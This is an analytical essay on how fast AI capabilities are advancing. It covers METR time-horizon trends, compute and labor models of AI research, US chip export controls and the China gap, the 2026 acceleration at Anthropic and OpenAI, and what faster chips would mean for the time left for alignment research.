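### Faster growth than the model allowed

Time horizons have since grown much faster than the earlier trend of doubling every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., METR, November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. At the old pace, the horizon would now be about seven hours and would take another 13 months to reach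 27.

There were signs of this before the model came out. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt expected the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of compute and developers could no longer expand it cheaply. The pace has held so far. By early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated the doubling time at about 3.5 months for models released since 2024.

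Progress still surprised forecasters who allowed for some acceleration. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes an earlier median forecast of a 24-hour time horizon at the end of 2026, made when the best model had a horizon of about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after that model, reached about 12 hours.

Measurement error probably can't explain a halving of the doubling time. The horizons themselves are very uncertain. METR (2026) reported in January that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had used estimates for the rest. But an error that affects all models equally changes their horizons without changing how fast the horizons grow. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times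 could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the doubling time wrong as well. The easy stretch that Fithian found, between 2 and 30 minutes, may have contributed to the speed-up in 2024, but the best models had passed it by March 2025.

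Research compute would have to grow 8- to 15-fold a year to produce a 3.6-month doubling time on its own. Historically it grew 3- to 4-fold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*, which found no sign that developers' compute costs were rising faster than before. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR also judged that changes in the growth of training compute don't explain the recent speed-up at Anthropic, though Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

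So at least one part of the model no longer holds. It could be γ, which might have risen to a new level if reinforcement learning taught models to do much longer tasks with the same effective compute. Compute could then still be the only limit on research, and a doubling would still be worth 5.8 months. The second equation could also have failed, if something other than experiment compute is now producing better algorithms. AI labor is the obvious candidate, and it would make the lower rows of the table more realistic.

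We can't tell from the horizon trend which explanation is right, but there is some other evidence for the second. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that extra labor has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without compute running short, which rules out the strictest views of compute bottlenecks. Davidson still thinks that such bottlenecks could appear later, and that progress could slow if many new algorithms work only at larger scales. The assumption that compute alone limits research does look too strict for 2026, but compute is still important.

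### Tasks that are harder to check

The 3.6-month figure may also overstate how fast AI is improving at other kinds of work, because METR's main tasks have clear goals and answers that a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found that the speed-up that began with reasoning models was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best.

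*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, time horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap also grew between June and October. Some gap is expected, because real projects are messier than test tasks, and METR has always warned that its horizons don't carry over directly to ordinary jobs. The gap's growth is more significant because it suggests that the old trend may be less out of date for messy work than for tasks with checkable answers.

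How much hardware matters depends on which skills are needed to build a dangerous system. If the work is mostly writing and testing code, where AI is improving fastest, a doubling of compute may bring the system forward by only two or three months. If it depends on judgment about which research to pursue, progress may be slower and more dependent on larger models, and the same doubling could bring the system forward by closer to the full 5.8 months.

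### When AI does the research

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, builds AI labor into its forecasts from the start. In the first of its three stages, AI takes over coding until an "Automated Coder" could replace a leading company's entire coding staff. In the second, AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing directions and learning from experiments, until a "Superhuman AI Researcher" can replace the human researchers as well. In the third, AI improves itself, possibly as far as superintelligence.

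The model starts with METR's trend and slows it to account for slower growth in compute and staff. It then speeds the trend up to account for AI's help with research and the assumption that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. In most of the group's simulations, better software contributes more than half of the progress toward AGI, but compute still limits the later stages. Once AI has automated most coding, further improvements in coding help less and less because the company lacks the compute to run all the experiments it could write.

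METR's Thomas Kwa cut the model's 33 parameters to 8, which makes the role of compute easier to see. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) calculates research output as:

R = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ

L is human labor, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. People work only on the remaining tasks, so if f is 0.5, each of those tasks gets twice as much labor. As effective compute grows, f rises along an S-shaped curve that never quite reaches 1.

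With every parameter at the middle of Kwa's range for early 2026, doubling compute raises f from 37.5% to about 43%. That increases effective human labor by 10% but raises research output by only 2%, because α is small. The extra experiments raise research output by 61%. So even in a model where AI automates nearly all research, better chips help researchers mainly by letting them run more experiments.

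Kwa initially assumes that software efficiency improves fivefold a year and compute grows 2.6-fold. Effective compute then grows 13-fold a year, so a one-off doubling initially puts developers 3.2 months ahead, almost the same as in the second row of the table. Although Kwa assumes that compute growth slows after 2029, the median simulation still reaches 99% automation in 2032. The date depends most on how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how readily better models lead to more automation. The balance between labor and compute in research has little effect because both are growing fast.

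Other uncertainties are far larger than any of these hardware effects. According to METR, changing one parameter in the full AI Futures Model can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter, which nobody can measure well, sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier.

Slower compute growth mainly pushes back the later dates in these forecasts. AI Futures Project told a reader that the distribution has a long right tail partly because compute and human labor grow more slowly in later years. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives separate forecasts for the Automated Coder. Eli Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. Compute growth over the next few months can barely change the 2027 date, but growth during the 2030s could change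 the 2070 date a great deal if AI still hasn't reached the milestone by then.

The group has moved its forecasts earlier during 2026. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because time horizons were doubling faster than expected (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). By August, his median was November 2027. METR then estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the increase. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold (2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

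Everyone in the group now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. When they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median date was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The model's recent miss was large enough to warrant some caution, and the group has no firm explanation for it.

If these dates are even roughly right, chips that engineers are designing now will come too late to affect the first Superhuman AI Researcher. Even if yearly chip gains jumped today, a milestone one year away would arrive at most 2.4 months sooner. Hardware could matter more after the first Superhuman AI Researcher exists. In some simulations from AI Futures Project's model, AI goes from automating research to superintelligence within months. In others the acceleration fades, and AI reaches superintelligence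 only after developers get more compute.

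## What has happened where chips were scarce?

If extra compute brings advanced capabilities forward, a shortage should delay them. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, while American developers have been limited only by their budgets and by how many chips factories could make. The restrictions created a natural experiment, with American developers as the comparison group, but an imperfect one because the rules kept changing and Chinese companies found ways around them.

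### Four years of export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. Its 2022 rules stopped Nvidia from selling the H100 in China, so Nvidia offered the H800, a version that did arithmetic about as fast but had slower connections to other chips. BIS restricted the H800 in late 2023. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, BIS also began that year to require a license to supply Chinese companies' branches abroad.

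In January 2025, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Four months later, under a new administration, it announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the resulting confusion about which older requirements still applied. Chinese companies may have taken advantage of this confusion to get Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, according to a Reuters report summarized by Quartz (2026). In May 2026, BIS responded that the 2023 license requirement had remained in force throughout.

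Meanwhile, BIS had loosened another part of the controls. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, since January 2026 BIS has reviewed case by case applications to sell chips such as the H200 to China. Before that, it presumed it would refuse them. Sellers must certify, among other things, that there is enough supply in the United States.

Chinese developers could also rent chips in other countries without importing any. To stop this, BIS issued a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Suppliers now need a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a rating of about 15,800, so the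 limit equals about 760 H100s. BIS also began requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

Data centers that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. It is therefore too early for any comparison of models to show much effect from this rule.

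### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the best-known model from a Chinese company with limited access to chips. Its final training run took 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours, or 11 times as many.

Josephson credits a mixture of experts, multi-head latent attention and mixed-precision training. Multi-head latent attention compresses what the model stores about earlier tokens, so the model needs less memory. Mixed-precision training uses shorter, less precise numbers where this does little harm.

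The mixture-of-experts design can explain almost all of the difference in hours, because only the parameters that a model uses for a given token add to the computation. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, whereas Llama uses all 405 billion, 10.9 times as many. Both companies trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so Llama needed about 11 times as much computation. DeepSeek's engineers therefore got about as much useful work out of each chip per hour as Meta's did, despite the slower connections. That was an achievement, but the elevenfold reduction in computation came from mixture of experts, which Google had used years earlier and Meta could also have chosen. Josephson adds that DeepSeek's most important methods work best at large scale, so the company still needed a lot of compute to benefit from them.

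The 2.788 million hours also leave out most of what it takes to develop a model, including earlier experiments, failed runs, salaries and the compute for serving users. Cunningham and colleagues' figures suggest that developers used only about a tenth of their research compute on final runs in 2024. If that was true of DeepSeek, the whole effort took closer to 28 million hours.

DeepSeek-V3 is also weak evidence about severe scarcity. DeepSeek trained it on chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules, and those chips were nearly as good as the best American ones. A developer limited to much slower chips would be in a worse position.

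### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single index of capability. By this measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Up to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a similar method, borrowed from the analysis of school exams. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as an exam question with difficulty δ. The chance that the model succeeds is:

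p = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the values of ability (θ) and difficulty (δ) that best fit all the results, then looks up when American models reached the same ability as the Chinese one. In April 2026 it judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months before. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked only about two months behind. CAISI's estimate is probably more reliable because it had chosen its tests in advance and included some private ones.

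The gap then seems to have narrowed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. In July the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, used preliminary results to place Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index and concluded that the US still led, despite headlines such as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

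| Chinese model | Date | Months behind | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of 2023 to 2025 | | 7 on average | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | About 6 | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 | scaling01 |

The measured gap depends heavily on the test. On an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gives more weight to coding and agent tasks, scaling01 put Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. The Decoder reported that the model beat every American rival at designing web pages but solved about 39% of the hardest FrontierMath problems, compared with nearly 90% for some American models.

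Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reported that by December the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by 18 points on the Artificial Analysis index, up from 4 in January. Some of the increase came from a new version of the index, which relies more on unpublished questions and complex agent tasks. American companies had also released several strong models in quick succession. In little more than a month, the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1.

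These gaps don't follow the changes in the controls closely. Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, after the first controls, so it can't show how far behind Chinese models would have been without them. The gap narrowed between April and July 2026, after BIS loosened its policy on the H200 and while Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad. But there are only three estimates for that period, and scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back their strongest models. The gap widened in the autumn, before the rule on renting could have had much effect.

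The gap in capability can also grow while the gap in months stays constant. When time horizons doubled every seven months, a model seven months behind could handle tasks half as long as the leader's. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a model that far behind can handle tasks only about a quarter as long.

### What Moonshot expects

The most direct evidence about the rule on renting is a forecast. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), unnamed people familiar with the matter said that Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. They said Moonshot expects this gap to double to a year or longer if it loses its overseas compute entirely.

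If the forecast is right, Moonshot's next major model would come at least six months late. Nobody has published what share of Moonshot's compute is overseas, so it isn't possible to calculate the delay per unit of compute lost. If the share were half, and the work took twice as long on the remaining chips, the interval between major models would double, but other shares are just as plausible. A model released after a year would also benefit from a year of new methods, so Moonshot's progress might slow by less than half. People close to a Chinese AI company may also have reasons to exaggerate the harm, such as excusing a late product.

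The same report describes how Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, adapted. The company had planned to release a model with about 3 trillion parameters in November, but instead released a smaller one built on an existing model with 750 billion. It said a new design made the smaller model as capable as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. One person said the new chip rule could delay the larger model until early 2027 or later.

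### Other explanations for the gap

That person also blamed part of Z.ai's delay on OpenAI and Anthropic getting better at preventing distillation, a method Chinese developers have used to train models on the answers of more capable ones. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also describes the chip restrictions and the obstacles to distillation as coming at the same time. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay came from the loss of chips.

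Distillation probably made the shortage of chips look less harmful in the earlier record than it was. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a November report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee was arguing for tougher policies, however, and scaling01, who agrees that distillation helped, points out that nobody knows by how much. Catching up also usually takes fewer resources than leading, and Chinese developers could learn from published research and from seeing which approaches had worked for others.

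Smuggled chips, chips bought before a ban and rented chips all gave Chinese developers more compute than the rules suggest, so the controls are evidence about a milder shortage than BIS intended. BIS cited the risk of diversion to China when it added the five countries to its license requirements. We don't know how large the shortage was, because there is no reliable count of the chips obtained in these three ways.

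Differences in funding may have widened the gap independently of the controls. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts private AI investment at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a 23-fold difference. These figures exclude government money, which is important in China. Still, even without the controls, Chinese companies would probably have bought far fewer chips than American ones. A shortage of researchers is a less likely explanation, since China produces 23.2% of the world's AI publications and fewer AI specialists now move to the United States.

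The controls may also have helped American developers. When factories can't make enough chips for everyone, a chip that Nvidia can't sell in China goes to another customer, quite possibly an American AI company. Some of the gap could then come from faster progress in the United States rather than slower progress in China.

### How large an effect fits the evidence?

Epoch AI's compute estimates allow a rough comparison with the model in the previous section. OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though Epoch AI marks this figure as speculative. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November, with about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a sixteenth as much. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time.

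A developer with a sixteenth of the compute would be about 23 months behind if compute alone drove progress and grew 4.17-fold a year, or about 13 months behind if algorithms also improved threefold a year for everyone. But Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking less than seven months after OpenAI's o3 passed that model's score on Epoch AI's index in April 2025. A sixteenth is four halvings, so each halving of training compute corresponded to less than two months of delay.

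It would be a mistake to apply that figure to the whole industry, because Moonshot could learn from American models trained with far more compute. If every developer had a sixteenth as much compute, there would be no such models to learn from, and the delay per halving would probably be longer. But some of Moonshot's delay may have come from having less money, and training compute doesn't include the chips each company used for experiments.

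The Chinese case therefore suggests that a developer with much less compute can stay within several months of the leaders, rather than falling years behind, as long as it can learn from them. It doesn't show that the controls caused the delay, because the difference in money might have produced a similar gap anyway. For a change that affects every developer at once, such as a better chip on general sale, the evidence fits a shift of two months per doubling of compute about as well as it fits the upper limit of 5.8 months.

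## Did hardware cause the acceleration of 2026?

Chinese developers stayed within several months of their American rivals with much less compute, which raises doubt about how much hardware matters. Anthropic's models also began improving about twice as fast in the past year, and faster growth in training compute apparently wasn't the reason.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The evidence comes from METR, whose staff studied Anthropic's research from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal records of training compute, staffing, AI use and test scores, including scores for unreleased models. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though companies give it access and free use of their models.

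METR's main public measure is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval is too narrow because, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

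The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. This may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. The choice of tests matters too. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's, which depends more on mathematics at the top end.

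Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear goals, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They relied partly on evidence the public can't see, because Anthropic redacted more than half of what METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what limits the research, which an outsider would most need to judge the role of hardware. Anthropic said the redactions protect information that could speed up other developers.

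METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's employees disagreed about the cause. In Brinsa's account, one researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but AI had led them to try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

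The cause of the acceleration matters under Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold that is crossed when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, provided that AI plausibly explains the increase and compute doesn't. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of its Risk Report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed its early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

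### From doubled progress to a tenfold gain

If AI labor caused the doubling, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

The calculation starts from effective compute. If training compute keeps to its old pace, better algorithms have to supply all the extra growth. Let s be the share of growth that used to come from training compute. To double the total, algorithmic progress must speed up by this factor:

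(2 − s)/(1 − s)

Algorithms would have to improve 2.5 times as fast if compute's share, s, is a third, and 3 times as fast if it is a half. Cotra's own estimate is about 2.5 to 3, widened to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. Most published estimates put compute's share higher. Ho and colleagues' work implies a share of 61%, in which case algorithms would have to improve 3.6 times as fast.

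Finding better algorithms takes experiment compute as well as labor. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas function that weights the two equally, so research effort rises with the square root of labor. If experiment compute stays on its old path, the 2- to 3-fold speed-up requires 4 to 9 times as much labor.

The last step accounts for good ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the new pace takes more and more labor. Cotra thinks that after several months it might require about a tenfold gain in labor, but calls the figure very uncertain.

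Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold productivity gain from AI as one where the company would be equally happy to lose all its AI help and instead have every employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. A tenfold gain in this sense is not the same as having a team ten times as large, because people in large teams wait for each other and duplicate work.

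Two other pieces of evidence suggest a large gain, but neither is strong. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Such polls measure how fast people feel they are working, and METR gave them little weight. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If the code was as good and concise as before, every model Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

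Cotra's answer depends heavily on how research combines labor and compute. The table shows the gain in labor needed before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find:

| Assumption | If algorithms improve twice as fast | If they improve three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Labor and experiment compute count equally, compute on its old path | 4 | 9 |
| Labor has an exponent of 0.55, compute on its old path | 3.5 | 7.4 |
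| Labor has an exponent of one third, compute on its old path | 8 | 27 |
| Experiment compute rises above its old path by as much as labor | 2 | 3 |

The exponent of one third is close to the one in the earlier model of OpenAI's research. The bottom row matters most for hardware because, if it is right, chips caused a good part of the acceleration.

### Did experiment compute grow faster?

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues for something like the bottom row. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but did not publicly rule out faster growth in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. If AI makes researchers three times as productive, they have three times as many ideas to test, and the company has a strong reason to give them more chips. One Anthropic researcher told METR that writing code no longer held up the work, but ideas and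 compute still did.

Suppose AI multiplies labor by K and Anthropic also multiplies experiment compute by K. In Tadepalli's formula, software progress is proportional to labor to the power of 0.55 times compute to the power of 0.45, so it speeds up by a factor of K⁰·⁵⁵ × K⁰·⁴⁵, which equals K. On a logarithmic scale, labor accounts for 55% of the speedup and compute for 45%. Dividing METR's 80% in the same way attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI labor and 36% to experiment compute, leaving 20% for everything else.

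This argument concerns what Anthropic had reason to do, and Tadepalli has no figures for the compute Anthropic actually used. Under the formula, Anthropic also had no reason to move money from staff to chips within a fixed budget, because the best split stays at 55 to 45 however productive the staff become. To get more chips for research, it would have had to increase its total research spending or take chips from training and serving customers.

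Either would probably become more expensive the further it went, and Tadepalli allows for this. AI labor's share of the joint effect would rise from 55% to 80% if each doubling of experiment compute made the next unit about 2.5 times as expensive. Costs could rise that steeply with chips as scarce as they have been in 2026, but Tadepalli doubts it. Anthropic presumably puts a lot of effort into dividing up its chips, so it would be unlikely to leave its researchers short for a whole year. I would therefore treat 36% as a rough upper figure for experiment compute rather than a best guess.

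### OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves

OpenAI's progress also sped up, on a measure that leaves out the later stages of training. In November, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The steeper line covers only a few months of releases, so its slope could still change a good deal.

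A scaling law with steady growth in compute predicts the opposite pattern, a curve that flattens over time.

Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4, 2026. Like OpenAI's, it falls over time, but the levels of the two curves can't be compared because OpenAI's comes from its private code. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. It warns against relying on loss alone, because loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning.

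*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example of a large capability gain that pretraining loss didn't reflect. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Lorica also describes Anthropic's concern that using loss to limit AI development would give companies an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

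Reinforcement learning could explain a rise in Anthropic's test scores, but it can't directly explain a fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, so the two accelerations may have different causes.

### Reinforcement learning arriving late

The pseudonymous LessWrong writer nostalgebraist (2024) thinks Anthropic's speed-up may be a repeat of one that OpenAI had earlier. The argument appears in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024 and now covers METR's assessment. Progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled its pace in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Nearly all of that increase came from OpenAI, and Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Each company has sped up once, and the frontier isn't moving at four times its original pace, as it would be after two successive doublings.

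On this view, Anthropic was late in applying reinforcement learning to reasoning on a large scale. If so, its progress should stay at the new rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI labor is the main cause, progress should keep accelerating as the models improve, and other companies with equally good agents should see the same acceleration.

The public data fit either explanation so far. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers would make sense if OpenAI had made the same change earlier, because METR's comparison period begins in March 2024 and so includes OpenAI's faster progress. METR also thinks factors other than AI mattered in late 2025, when the speed-up began. But METR saw evidence that nostalgebraist did not, and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI.

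Larger models could also explain some of the rise. Anthropic's scores jumped with Mythos, a family of models larger than its earlier Opus line. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI), grants that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos, with progress then continuing at its earlier pace. That explanation is hard to defend when the unreleased models are included, because they continue the steeper trend.

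dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, tried a mixture, refitting METR's data with a jump at Mythos and a change of slope. The slope after the jump was 1.63 times the earlier one, so part of the apparent doubling could be a one-time gain from size. A jump of this kind is compatible with METR's finding about compute. If Mythos was on the long-run trend in training compute and the latest Opus models were below it, scores would leap without any faster growth in compute. dprkay still thinks the pace is now about double, but that it was closer to 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026.

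### Repaired pretraining and idle compute

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers an explanation for OpenAI's loss curve that doesn't depend on AI researchers having helped. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. It then fixed the problems and released a model known as Spud around March 2026, close to the bend in the curve. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After that, OpenAI could quickly train larger models on compute it already had. gw estimates that the model behind OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs came five or six months after Spud. That would be enough time for a very large training run, which outsiders think takes three or four months. gw doesn't claim to be certain that this is what happened, but thinks other explanations should have to improve on it.

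As a rough check, Microsoft AI's formula from this year implies that lowering the loss from 0.90 to 0.878, about a year's progress for OpenAI before the bend, takes 1.9 times as much compute. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing more than fourfold a year, and methods were also improving, so OpenAI's pretraining does seem to have lagged.

Progress over the whole period looks much more ordinary than progress in its last few months. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a loss of 0.91, and the mathematics model of about September 2026 had a loss of 0.76. By the same formula, that improvement takes about 900 times as much effective compute, which is sevenfold growth a year. With training compute growing 4.17-fold a year and algorithms improving threefold a year, effective compute would have grown 12.5-fold a year.

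This calculation only weakly supports gw, because Microsoft AI fitted its formula to different models and text. The answer depends heavily on the loss of an ideal predictor, which the formula sets at 0.696. If that loss were 0.6 for OpenAI's code, the improvement would take only about 40 times as much effective compute. If it were just below 0.76, the improvement would take far more than 900 times as much.

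If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its saved research and idle compute, and it should fall more steadily at a company whose pretraining never stalled. If AI labor is driving the change, the steep fall should continue and eventually appear at other companies. Both explanations can be true. AI agents were weaker while OpenAI was doing the research behind Spud, so they probably contributed less to that model than to its successors.

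### What compute still contributes

AI progress at Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, so something else can speed it up. This rules out any forecast in which capability depends on training compute alone. Holding the growth of training compute steady would not have prevented the acceleration at Anthropic.

Compute may still contribute to progress even if better algorithms caused the acceleration. If training compute grows 4.17-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, compute supplies 57% of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. If faster algorithmic improvement then doubles the overall pace, compute's share falls to 28%, but it still multiplies effective compute by 4.17 every year. If training compute stopped growing at that point, progress would immediately slow by 28%, even if algorithmic research continued at the same pace.

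The research would suffer as well, because AI labor runs on chips. According to dprkay's reading of a chart published by OpenAI, a researcher at the 90th percentile was using about $7,500 worth of tokens a day by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. OpenAI's real cost may be only a tenth of that, but even then spending could double only a few more times before it became unaffordable. Cheaper inference would let OpenAI keep adding AI labor for longer. Better chips can therefore support an acceleration that is counted as algorithmic progress.

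Hardware could have contributed even if the rival explanations are right. Large-scale reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, and a company can expand it by moving chips from pretraining without increasing its total compute. In gw's account, OpenAI's idle chips were counted in the compute statistics before they did much for its models. Hardware can thus raise capabilities well after a company buys it, and comparing the growth of compute and capabilities in the same year would miss the connection.

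The acceleration does change how many months sooner a new chip brings advanced AI. If algorithms improve regardless of compute, a one-off doubling now brings it 1.6 months sooner instead of 3.3, but the upper limit is still 5.8 months. The true figure gets closer to that limit as research depends more on AI agents, which need chips both to run and to carry out their experiments.

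## What would earlier arrival do to alignment research?

The harm from losing a few months depends on how many months researchers had to spare. Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that a dangerous capability is four years away and the alignment work it calls for takes three, leaving a margin of 12 months. If chips improve 2.0-fold a year instead of 1.41-fold, the capability comes about nine months sooner, as calculated earlier. That shortens the wait by a fifth but cuts the margin by almost four fifths, to less than three months.

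Better chips may speed up alignment work as well. AI development in this example goes 1.24 times as fast as before, and the margin depends on how much of the alignment work does the same:

| Case | Alignment work takes (months) | Capability arrives after (months) | Margin (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace of chip improvement | 36 | 48 | 12 |
| Faster chips, alignment work no faster | 36 | 38.6 | 2.6 |
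| Faster chips, half the alignment work 1.24 times as fast | 32.5 | 38.6 | 6.1 |
| Faster chips, all of it 1.24 times as fast | 28.9 | 38.6 | 9.6 |

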